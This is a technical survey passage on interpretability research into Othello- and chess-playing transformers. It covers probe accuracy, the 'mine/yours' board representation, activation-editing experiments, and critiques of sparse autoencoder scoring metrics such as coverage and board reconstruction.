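To test whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, only slightly fewer than the 27 per cent they misclassified on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

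Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the accuracy of linear probes depended on how the squares were labelled. Probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move, were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Linear probes for black, white and empty never got above about 75 per cent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, obtained almost the same two figures.

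The gap follows from simple algebra. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is then black when $m\tau = +1$ and white when $m\tau = -1$. Suppose the model stores $m$ and $\tau$ along two separate directions. Any linear readout of the two has the form $\alpha m + \beta\tau + b$, with these values:

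| Disc | To move | $m$ | $\tau$ | Colour | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | $+1$ | $+1$ | Black | $\alpha + \beta + b$ |
| Yours | White | $-1$ | $-1$ | Black | $-\alpha - \beta + b$ |
| Mine | White | $+1$ | $-1$ | White | $\alpha - \beta + b$ |
| Yours | Black | $-1$ | $+1$ | White | $-\alpha + \beta + b$ |

The readout has the same average, $b$, over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can separate the colours. A hidden layer can separate them, since $m\tau = |m + \tau| - 1$ and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. This explains how the nonlinear probes succeeded on a model that stores the board linearly.

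The same reasoning roughly predicts the 75 per cent. On average over a whole game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied. A linear probe that recognises all 30 empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc would be right on 47 squares, or 73 per cent.

The derivation assumes that the model also represents whose turn it is. Baldwin trained a similar model in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and read the turn from its activations with a linear probe that was more than 99 per cent accurate. Relative colours also make sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", so the model can use one computation on every turn. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that draw information only from one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

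Probe accuracy varies little in the upper layers. In the most recent measurement, Cao and colleagues report 99.40 per cent at layer 5 (counting the eight layers from zero) and 99.48 per cent at layer 6. An accuracy of 99.4 per cent means about two wrong squares in every five boards. Empty squares raise this figure because they are easy to classify. Nanda and colleagues could tell them from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after only the first layer's attention step. Even if all the errors at layer 5 were on occupied squares, the probe would still get the disc colour right on about 98.9 per cent of them.

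Li and colleagues' result holds for more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

The choice of labels can decide the result of an SAE test. Suppose a latent perfectly detects "my disc on c4", where "my" refers to the player to move. If that player is equally likely to be black or white, only half of the latent's activations occur when the disc is black, and the latent is active for only half of the black discs on c4. Scored as a detector of "black disc on c4", it would have a precision and a recall of 0.5, even though it matches exactly what the model represents.

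### Changing the board inside the model

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed as the rules require. In each of 1,000 test cases, they chose one square and adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe classified its state differently. They started at the fourth layer and repeated the adjustment in every later one. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the model's $N$ most likely moves, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error.

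The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On a further 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen such positions in training, so these results are strong evidence that it computes legal moves from its internal board.

With relative colours, the edit becomes simple addition. If $w$ is the probe's direction for "mine" on some square, then

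$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

turns the disc on that square into one of the player's own, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues made this addition at each layer and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors. Baldwin went further and replaced the entire residual stream after a middle layer with a vector calculated only from the probe directions for a board from another game. The model still separated legal from illegal moves fairly well on the new board, so at that depth it seems to need little else to choose a move.

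These experiments also show where the board is a poor guide to what the model is doing. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, even though probe accuracy is near its peak there, presumably because the model has already used the board by then. They also trained a single-layer model whose board a linear probe could read with about 90 per cent accuracy, but edits did not change its moves as expected.

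Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the whole board could. The model may have shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. It doesn't rely on them entirely, since edits late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Baldwin found that flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares were not perpendicular. It is unclear whether the model stores the squares along overlapping directions or the probe learned a correlation between them in the data. This problem also affects comparisons between latents and probes.

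The model also represents more than what is on each square. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs had just been flipped, with an F1 of up to about 0.97, and subtracting the direction for flipped discs changed the predicted moves. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell legal from illegal moves and reached an AUROC of 0.94. A latent that doesn't match the contents of any square may therefore still correspond to a real feature.

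### The chess counterpart

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) applied the same approach to chess. The model has the same architecture as OthelloGPT but was trained on 16 million human games. It reads each game as text in standard notation and predicts one character at a time, so a move such as "Nf3" takes several tokens. It predicts a legal move in 99.8 per cent of cases. Linear probes can read the board from its activations, again only when they label the pieces as "mine" and "yours", and editing the internal board changes the model's moves.

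Because people played these games, the model could also learn about the players. Karvonen found that it estimates their skill, a feature that no description of the board would include. Adding a direction for high skill raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

Karvonen and colleagues described positions in both games using board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts about a position. Chess has six kinds of piece for each player and 64 squares, which gives $12 \times 64 = 768$ properties of the form "my knight is on f3". Othello has two kinds of disc, which gives $2 \times 64 = 128$ properties. The researchers left out empty squares in both games.

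In chess, they ignored pieces still on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so the token's place in the transcript is enough to guess much of the board. An SAE trained on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, had a board reconstruction score of 0.01 when these pieces were ignored and 0.52 when they were counted.

The second choice was to use only activations from just before white's move. This avoids the complications of relative colours, but it also makes "mine" and "white" equivalent throughout the test. A latent for white discs and a latent for the mover's discs would score the same, so the score cannot be used to tell which of the two the SAE has found.

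For chess, the researchers also listed more strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check or can attack two major pieces at once (a fork). The evidence that the model represents these properties is weaker. Linear probes had an F1 of 1.00 for check but only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. If an SAE has no good latent for forks, that may be because the model has no linear feature for them.

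### Scoring one latent at a time

The simplest way to score an SAE against the board is to take each board property and look for a latent that detects it. One criterion for detection is an AUROC above 0.9, but this excludes some latents that are active only when the property is present.

Suppose a latent is active at a constant strength on a share $r$ of the positions where a property holds and on a share $q$ of the others. If one position of each kind is drawn at random, the latent ranks them correctly when it is active only on the first, and wrongly when it is active only on the second. The rest are ties, which count as half. The result is

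$$\mathrm{AUROC} = r(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[rq + (1-r)(1-q)\big] = \frac{1 + r - q}{2}.$$

A latent that is never active when the property is absent has $q = 0$, so it needs a recall above 0.8 to pass. A latent that is active only when my disc is on c4 *and* yours is on d4 might be active in half of the positions with my disc on c4. Its AUROC for "my disc is on c4" would then be 0.75, so it would fail the criterion.

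A second approach compares directions instead of activations, by computing the cosine between a latent's decoder direction and the probe's direction for a square. This resembles the scores for synthetic data, except that the probe's direction is only a substitute for the true one. A probe learns whichever direction best separates the labels. If two squares tend to hold the same kind of disc, that direction can differ from the one the model uses to add the information, as in Baldwin's example of A1 and B2.

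The absolute cosine can therefore be below 1 even when both directions concern the same property. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the model records that a move has been played on a square and compared the resulting direction with the probe's direction for "empty". The two directions encode opposite facts, so a perfect match would have a cosine of $-1$, and the average was $-0.86$. This match would fail a strict threshold of 0.9, even though the researchers understood the mechanism behind it. But a much lower cosine can still be far above chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.035, and the best of 8,192 random directions would reach only about 0.17.

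### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues designed two scores for a whole dictionary. Both begin by turning each latent into a yes-or-no detector. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on the activation vector $x$, and $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest value it reaches on the data, then

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

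The researchers try ten thresholds, $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, because a latent may respond weakly to many things and strongly to only one. The best threshold is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so most of the useful activations are fairly weak compared with the maximum.

Coverage measures whether the dictionary has a separate, accurate detector for each property. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, the researchers find the latent with the highest F1 and then average these values:

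$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\, \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

A score of 1 means every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. The same latent may be the best detector for several properties.

Board reconstruction measures whether someone could recover the position by reading all the active latents together. It has two stages:

1. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each latent with every property that holds in at least 95 per cent of the positions where the latent is active. A latent can have several labels or none.
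2. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent with that label is active. They then compare the predicted board $\hat{b}_t(x)$ with the real board $b(x)$.

The score is the average over all positions in the test set $D$:

$$\mathrm{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\, \max_{t}\, F_1\big(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x)\big).$$

As written, the two formulas use the best threshold for each property or each position separately. For coverage, however, Karvonen and colleagues describe choosing one threshold for the whole dictionary, which cannot give a higher score. Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation suite, also define coverage with a single threshold. They calculate reconstruction slightly differently, pooling the squares of all positions into one F1, and they label a latent with a property only if the evidence includes at least ten positions.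 Small differences between the two papers' scores therefore mean little.

Unlike reconstruction, coverage requires high recall from a single latent, so the two scores can differ widely. For example, suppose a board has three squares, each holding either my disc or yours. This gives eight possible positions, all equally likely, and six properties. Suppose also that the dictionary has eight latents, one for each position, and that each is active only in that position.

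Consider the property "my disc is on the first square", which is true in four of the eight positions. A latent for one of these four is always right when active, so its precision is 1. But it is active in only one of the four, so its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4.$$

No other latent scores higher, and the best score is the same for all six properties, so coverage is 0.4. Yet the dictionary reconstructs every board perfectly, because exactly one latent is active in any position and its three labels give the correct contents of all three squares.

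Two other dictionaries help interpret these numbers, one with a separate latent for each property and one with a single latent that is active in every position.

| Dictionary | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each property | 1 | 1 |
| One latent for each whole position | 0.4 | 1 |
| One latent that is always active | 0.67 | 0 |

The useless dictionary has higher coverage than the one that records the whole board. It fails on reconstruction because its only latent is right about any property half the time, far below the 95 per cent required for a label. The coverage of latents for whole patterns falls quickly as the patterns grow. On a similar board with five squares, one latent for each position would give a coverage of only 0.12, though reconstruction would still be perfect.

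### Why low coverage can still mean useful latents

The result for the constant latent holds generally. If a property is true in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always active has precision $p$ and recall 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The constant latent gets this score while giving no information about whether the property holds on a particular board. The score is 0.67 for a property that holds half the time and 0.04 for one that holds in 2 per cent of positions. In the example above, the latent for a whole position scored 0.4, less than the constant latent, although it gave the contents of each square with certainty whenever it was active. A latent can therefore carry a lot of information despite a low F1, and a moderate F1 may not reflect any.

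The baseline is also much higher in Othello than in chess. A chess position has at most 32 pieces for 768 properties, so the average $p$ is at most 0.042 and a constant latent would have a coverage of at most 0.08. An average Othello board has about 34 discs for 128 properties, so the average $p$ is about 0.27 and a constant latent would have a coverage of about 0.4. The same coverage score is therefore more impressive in chess than in Othello.

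Board reconstruction largely avoids this problem but has other limits. The 95 per cent precision cut-off is arbitrary, and a latent at 94 per cent contributes nothing. The rule for combining latents can only add pieces to the predicted board, so if one latent wrongly indicates a disc on c4, other latents cannot correct it. Latents that each detect a whole board position can also achieve a perfect score, so a high score shows that the dictionary has kept the information in an easily readable form, but not that its latents are the units the model uses.

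Coverage relies on stronger assumptions about those units, since an SAE scores higher when it has a latent for each single property. If the model represents patterns of several discs, an SAE that recovered them faithfully would have a coverage below 1 by an unknown amount. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores depend on researchers' preconceptions about which properties to list.

### Whether Othello coverage can reach 1

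There is also some doubt about the scale on which the published Othello scores should be read. The highest coverage that Karvonen and colleagues obtained with an SAE on OthelloGPT was 0.52. But Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation suite counts three possible states for each square, "mine", "yours" and "blank", or 192 properties in all. It ignores the 64 blank ones when it computes F1 but still divides by 192. Only 128 properties can contribute to the sum, so the highest possible coverage is

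$$\frac{128}{192} \approx 0.667.$$

If this applies to the published score of 0.52, the dictionary reached 78 per cent of the maximum possible score, and its average F1 over the 128 real properties was 0.78.

There are two reasons to doubt that the 0.667 ceiling on coverage applies. Karvonen and colleagues define the Othello list as 128 properties, and their formula divides by the length of the list. They also report a coverage of 0.99 for linear probes in the same table, which would be impossible under that ceiling.

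The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the probe scores may come from a separate calculation. The probes have the same score for coverage and reconstruction, 0.99 in Othello and 0.98 in chess, so the researchers may have entered one F1 in both columns. The chess score supports this. A pawn can never stand on the first or last rank, so 32 of the 768 chess properties are always false. If these count as zero in the average, coverage cannot exceed 0.958, yet the table gives the probes 0.98. Either the researchers left out the impossible properties or they did not use the printed formula for the probes.

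Two more pieces of evidence suggest that the ceiling does apply. Cao and colleagues scored many SAEs, including some released by Karvonen and colleagues, and found that coverage peaked at about 0.5. They kept the division by 192 so that their scores could be compared with the earlier ones. If the published 0.52 were an average over 128 properties, the same dictionary would score only about 0.35 in the later test, and the maximum of 0.5 would have to come from much better dictionaries.

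The other clue is the score for an untrained network. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights and got a best coverage of 0.27. A single latent that was almost always active should have scored about 0.4 on the 128 properties. Dividing by 192 instead of 128 would reduce this to 0.27, the published figure. The match could be a coincidence if none of those SAEs had such a latent, but then the score would be surprisingly low.

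The true average is more likely to be 0.78 than 0.52, but the published descriptions are not enough to be sure. Rescoring one of the released dictionaries with both denominators could settle it. Even 0.78 would need to be compared with the constant latent's 0.4, not with zero.

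## What dictionaries trained on Othello and chess models recovered

Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Othello and chess models found few latents that accurately detect what is on a particular square. In the best cases, though, they could reconstruct nearly the whole board from all the active latents together. The two best-known figures are compatible because they measure these two different things. One study found accurate individual latents for 9 of 180 board properties, and another reported a board reconstruction score of 0.95.

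### Nine of 180 board properties

In March 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues reported how many board properties a standard SAE had found in an Othello model. They trained the model themselves, using OthelloGPT's design but 640,000 games instead of 20 million. Its error rate in predicting legal moves was about 5 per cent, far higher than OthelloGPT's.

Linear probes were first trained on the residual stream after layer 6 to decide what the SAE could reasonably find. The probes tested whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty, a total of 192 properties, and detected 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 concern the four central squares, which are never empty.

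The SAE had 1,024 latents and tied weights, so each latent used the same direction to read and rebuild the activations. About 122 latents were active on an average position, and the reconstruction left 17 per cent of the variance unexplained. Only 9 of the 180 properties had a latent that reached an AUROC of 0.9, and all nine were for empty squares. For disc colour, the best latent reached 0.86 on a corner square, and the best away from the corners reached 0.83.

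The SAE did best on the properties that are easiest to compute. The transcript shows directly which squares are empty. A disc in a corner can never turn over, so its colour depends only on who played it. For most other squares, the model has to track every flip. When Huben's team trained the SAE ten times from different starting points, it repeatedly did better on the corners and the ring of 12 squares around the centre.

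Some latents failed the test but still had a clear meaning. One was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly active when the squares from E2 to E6 did. It would score badly as a detector for any one of those squares. The researchers had no systematic way to search for such patterns and could only test one guess at a time, so the figure of 9 includes only one kind of latent, and the number of other meaningful latents is unknown.

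Readers of the report suggested that the tied weights or the late layer might explain the poor results. Huben's team found that untying the weights helped slightly and moving to the middle layers helped more. The total rose to 33 of 180, but the ring of squares between the inner ring and the edge still had almost no good latents. Another group had trained SAEs of several sizes on the original OthelloGPT, also at layer 6, and reported very similar results, so the weaker model is an unlikely explanation.

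The SAE had trained on only about 5 million different activation vectors, and one reader thought ten or a hundred times as much data would be reasonable. The researchers also had not checked whether the model could still predict legal moves from the SAE's reconstructions.

### Different latents in different layers

A month earlier, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a smaller Othello model with six layers and 128 dimensions. They trained a separate dictionary on the output of each attention and MLP step instead of on the residual stream, so each dictionary describes only what one step adds to the stream. This makes it easier to see where the model computes something.

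The kinds of latent changed with depth:

- In the first layer, many latents responded to the latest move, such as a disc played on a given square that flipped the disc above it.
- From the second layer to the fifth, many described the board, such as "the opponent's disc is on f1".
- In the last attention step, many indicated that a particular square was empty.
- In the last MLP step, many indicated that a particular move was legal, and these directly raised the model's output for that move.

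He et al. concluded that dictionary learning had found all the types of feature known from probing. A single latent for a single square is enough to show that a type was found, so this conclusion is compatible with a low count like the one Huben et al. reported.

Their main interest was in using latents to trace a computation. Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention step is close to a linear operation, so its effect on a later latent splits into a sum. If that latent has encoder direction $e$, its input at position $i$ is approximately

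$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} A^{h}_{ij}\, f_k(j)\; e^{\top} W^{h} d_k ,$$

apart from a bias. Here $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$, $W^h$ is the matrix the head applies to what it copies, and $f_k(j)$ and $d_k$ are the activation and decoder direction of an earlier latent $k$. Each term is the contribution of one earlier latent at one position through one head.

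In one game, the researchers traced a third-layer latent that represented the state of several neighbouring squares. One attention head copied information from the same player's previous move, where "mine" referred to that player's discs. Another head copied from the opponent's last move, where the model had recorded the opponent's discs as "mine", and these contributed to a latent that meant "yours". This is a plausible mechanism for keeping relative colours correct as the turn changes. In another example, the last three moves lay on one line. The three latents for those moves provided the largest inputs to a latent for a flipped disc, and the MLP combined them roughly like a logical "and".

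These are selected cases on particular inputs. In the first, the three largest contributions accounted for only a small part of the latent's activation, and most of the rest came from other latents with similar meanings. He et al. also counted about 1,000 active latents at each position across the whole model. Spread evenly over 12 dictionaries, that is roughly 80 per dictionary in a 128-dimensional space, which is not very sparse. They called their own training procedure suboptimal.

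### Rebuilding the board from many latents

Karvonen and colleagues carried out the largest test later in 2024. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, using the original OthelloGPT and the chess model. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and trained on 300 million tokens. The team varied the training method and the sparsity penalty, then reported the best score in each category:

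| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Board reconstruction is close to zero for the random models, so the SAEs did not simply recover the board from traces of the moves in the input. The SAEs still scored lower than the probes. If every error were a missed piece, an F1 of 0.95 would mean missing about three of the 34 discs on an average Othello board, and an F1 of 0.85 in chess would mean missing about a quarter of the pieces that had left their starting squares.

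The figures are maxima over hundreds of SAEs, and the best coverage and the best reconstruction may come from different ones. For chess, a second table in the same paper gives lower maxima of 0.41 and 0.67, perhaps because it covers fewer SAEs. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT at similar sparsity, with about 180 to 260 latents active, and found that reconstruction scores varied widely, from 0.46 to 0.94.

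Many of the useful latents in Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries detect combinations of pieces. One chess latent was active almost exclusively when a white knight stood on f3. When its activation exceeded half its maximum, there was also a black bishop on g4 98 per cent of the time. The two pieces often appear together in certain openings, so the latent may represent a familiar pattern. Another latent responded to a knight on e2 or e7, which are equivalent squares for White and Black.

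A random network is a weak baseline for judging what the SAE contributes, so Karvonen also scored the trained model's own MLP neurons, without an SAE. The neurons did surprisingly well, especially in Othello, although the SAEs reconstructed the board better. So some of the structure that an SAE appears to uncover is already visible in individual neurons.

### Why 9 of 180 and 0.95 are compatible

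Huben's team counted a property as found only if one latent could detect it almost alone. Board reconstruction can combine any number of latents to detect a property, provided that each is precise. A simple calculation shows how much the two scores can differ.

Suppose the dictionary has 15 latents for "my disc is on c4", and each is active in a random fifth of the positions where this is true and in no others. Each latent has a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33 and its AUROC, by the formula given earlier, is 0.6. By Huben's criterion the property is missing. But all 15 latents are inactive in only $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5 per cent, of the positions with the disc, so predicting the disc whenever at least one latent is active would give an F1 of 0.98.

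Combining latents also combines their false activations. If each of the 15 had a precision of 0.95, their errors were independent, and the property held half the time, the group's precision would be only about 0.87. A reconstruction score of 0.95 therefore suggests that many latents were well above the 95 per cent cut-off, or that fewer of them shared each square.

The coverage scores in the later study are also consistent with Huben's low count. For a latent with no false positives, an F1 of 0.52 corresponds to a recall of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.68. If the average F1 was really 0.78, as the probable ceiling on the published scores implies, the recall would be 0.64 and the AUROC 0.82. In either case, a typical best latent of this kind would fall short of an AUROC threshold of 0.9.

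The two studies used different lists of properties. Karvonen and colleagues left out empty squares, so none of Huben's nine successes would have counted in their test. They also used larger SAEs, much more data and untied weights, so some of the improvement may be real and not just a result of the scoring. Computing board reconstruction for Huben's original dictionary would show how much of it is real.

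### Pins, forks and other chess concepts

Karvonen and colleagues also scored their SAEs on the strategic chess properties and repeated the test on a chess model with random weights. The comparison with the random model changes how several of the scores look:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
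| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can capture the opponent's queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The most impressive success is en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one's own. The opportunity is rare, the transcript doesn't mark it, and the SAEs trained on the random model barely detected it. The perfect score for check is less remarkable, because chess notation adds a plus sign to any move that gives check. The high score for having a queen means little, since an SAE trained on the random model does almost as well. Both players begin with a queen, so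 a latent that responds to the early part of the game will usually be right.

The dictionaries fail most clearly on the ability to give check. A linear probe scores 0.93, so the information is present in linear form, but the best latent scores only 0.54, hardly more than the 0.52 on a random network. A latent that was always active would also score 0.52 if the property held in about 35 per cent of positions, so the best latent may capture very little about it.

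The low scores for pins and forks may only mean that the model has no linear feature for them. Karvonen and colleagues found a precise latent for a special case of pins, moves that respond to a check along a diagonal by creating a pin. A latent this specific can be accurate whenever it is active and still miss most pins, which is consistent with the low reconstruction score of 0.20.

### Whether SAEs reveal more than probes

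Linear probes beat SAEs at recovering the board state in all of these comparisons. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argued in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* that SAEs give more insight because they separate distinct and compositional features, while probes mainly find whatever helps with classification.

The evidence comes from two sets of maps of the Othello board. The SAE maps show how often each square appeared among the top latents of ten SAEs trained from different starting points, using the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 from each SAE. These maps have clear patterns, with corners and edges prominent in the first layer and central squares in later ones. The probe maps show how many MLP neurons had weights with a cosine similarity above 0.2 to the probe direction for "my disc" on each square, and they look more scattered.

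The two maps measure different things, so the contrast between them cannot support the claim. The SAE map shows which squares latents can classify, while the neuron map shows which neurons have weights similar to a probe direction, which depends on how the model spreads a computation over its neurons. The threshold for the SAE maps was also low. A latent that is active in half of the positions where a square is empty, and in 9 per cent of the others, has an AUROC above 0.7.

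Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which the opponent cannot flip for the rest of the game. By their labelling rule, a disc is stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or surrounded by stable discs. They found matching latents mainly in layers 2 to 4. One layer 4 latent had an AUROC above 0.8 for disc stability on 26 squares.

Many of these scores could come from latents that track something simpler than stability. A layer 2 latent had an AUROC of 0.95 for the stability of one corner, then 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for the next four squares along the edge. A latent that detects a disc in that corner would produce this kind of decline, because under the labelling rule an edge disc usually becomes stable through an unbroken chain from a corner. Another latent showed the same pattern starting from a different corner. A latent that matches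 26 squares at once might only respond to a late stage of the game, when many discs are stable. The team acknowledged that results varied between the two training runs they compared, and that simpler features for edges and corners could explain the apparent stability latents.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also gives direct evidence that the probes do more than pick up a convenient correlation. A probe for each square at layer 5 classified the square's state correctly in 99.4 per cent of cases. The researchers then removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33 per cent, the chance level for three equally common classes. The researchers presumably balanced the classes, because nearly half of all squares are empty over a game and always guessing "empty" would otherwise score higher than 33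 per cent. If so, the model has only one linear copy of each square's state, and the first probe found all of it.

Unlike a probe, an SAE can find properties that no one has thought to label, such as Huben's line of white discs. Du and colleagues' comparison does not isolate this advantage. To test the claim about stability, researchers would have to train a probe on the same stability labels and compare it with the SAE on one metric.

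### Finding a rule for each latent

Most of these studies start with a list of properties and look for matching latents. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) starts with the latents and looks for a rule that describes each one. Because a rule can mention more than one square, this method can also describe latents that represent several squares.

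Zhang used a 6-by-6 board and a six-layer model with 128 dimensions, which predicted legal moves with 99.6 per cent accuracy. For each layer he trained a JumpReLU SAE with 8,192 latents. He trained the SAEs to keep the model's predictions accurate while using few latents, rather than to rebuild the activations as in the other studies. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent.

He then fitted a decision tree to each latent that was active often enough to analyse. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, which here led to a prediction of whether the latent was active. The trees could draw on about 700 facts about the position, including the contents of squares, recent moves, flipped discs and the number of legal moves. These are the shares of latents that a tree predicted with an F1 above 0.99:

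| Layer | Latents analysed | F1 above 0.99 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 617 | 221 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 714 | 201 | 28.2% |
| 2 | 663 | 137 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 351 | 54 | 15.4% |
| 4 | 460 | 47 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 4,108 | 280 | 6.8% |

Zhang interprets the trend as a shift from simple facts in early layers to complex representations in later ones. The results up to layer 4 fit this interpretation, since both the share and the count fall. But the count is highest in the last layer, where the share is low because the SAE used so many more latents. On average, 256 latents were active at once in a 128-dimensional space, so the description was not sparse in any useful sense.

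The scores may also overstate how well the rules fit rare latents, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive cases. Suppose a latent is active in 1 per cent of positions, and its rule matches all of them and 1 per cent of the rest. In a balanced sample, the F1 is 0.995. In real games, only about half of the positions that fit the rule would activate the latent, and the F1 would be 0.67.

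Zhang's thesis also compares single trees with random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. He reports that a single tree reached an F1 above 0.9 for at least 70 per cent of SAE latents, and concludes that the main obstacle is the list of facts, not the simplicity of the trees. His main results imply a lower figure of about 50 per cent over all layers. He does not reconcile the two figures, so the exact share of latents left unexplained is uncertain.

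The simplest rules match the earlier findings closely. One latent in layer 0 was active as long as nobody had played on square 8, and latents in layers 2 and 3 did the same for squares 16 and 27. Outside the four central squares, a square that nobody has played on is empty, so these latents, which Zhang describes as tracking the move history, are the same kind that made up all nine of Huben's successes.

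Zhang also tested whether the model uses what the latents encode by changing them during one 32-move game. When he set the layer 2 latent for "nobody has played on square 16" to zero, the model's probability of playing there fell by more than 90 per cent at each of the 14 points where the move was legal. This is strong evidence that the model used what that latent encodes in that game.

Changing the colour of a disc took more effort, because Zhang had to set ten latents in layer 4 to zero to remove the information that an opposing disc stood on square 20. The probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc then rose from 20 to 34 per cent, while changing an unrelated latent had almost no effect. The starting value is suspicious, because those moves were illegal on the real board and should have had a probability near zero. Either the model already represented this position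 incorrectly or the list of moves was wrong. A second test, on square 14, is more convincing because the probability rose from 1 to 22 per cent.

The SAEs preserve the model's accuracy very well, but this does not show, as Zhang argues it does, that any latents without a clear rule must reflect the model's own representations and not a failure of training. An SAE can preserve the predictions while using the wrong directions, as in the wizard-and-wand example.

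### Where the studies agree

Empty squares are easier to find than the colour of a disc. All of the first successes in Huben's test and the simplest SAE rules in Zhang's were for empty squares. Colour is also spread over more latents. Zhang needed ten latents to remove one disc, and He et al. found many latents with overlapping meanings. Karvonen et al. got high reconstruction scores by pooling latents that individually miss many of the positions they should detect.

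Across the studies, latents for single squares become less common in later layers. Huben's team found the most in layers 2 and 3. He et al. found board latents mainly in the middle of their smaller model and latents for legal moves at the end. In Zhang's SAEs, the share of latents with a simple rule falls throughout the layers. The layers are not strictly comparable across studies because the models differ in depth and the researchers trained their dictionaries on different parts of the models.

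In OthelloGPT's upper layers, a dictionary can encode most of the board even when few of its latents correspond to single squares. Linear probes remain accurate in these layers, and the best SAEs after the sixth layer still reconstruct the board with an F1 of 0.95.

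## Why features for single squares are often missing

There are three main explanations for why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on OthelloGPT have so few latents for single squares. Researchers may have trained the SAEs poorly, the sparsity penalty may favour latents that combine several squares, or the model may work with patterns of discs instead of single squares. Poor training seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall. Good evidence supports each of the other two explanations, but they are hard to tell apart because either would produce latents for combinations of squares.

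### How much better training helped

By untying the weights and moving to earlier layers, Huben's team recovered 24 of the 171 missing properties, or 14 per cent.

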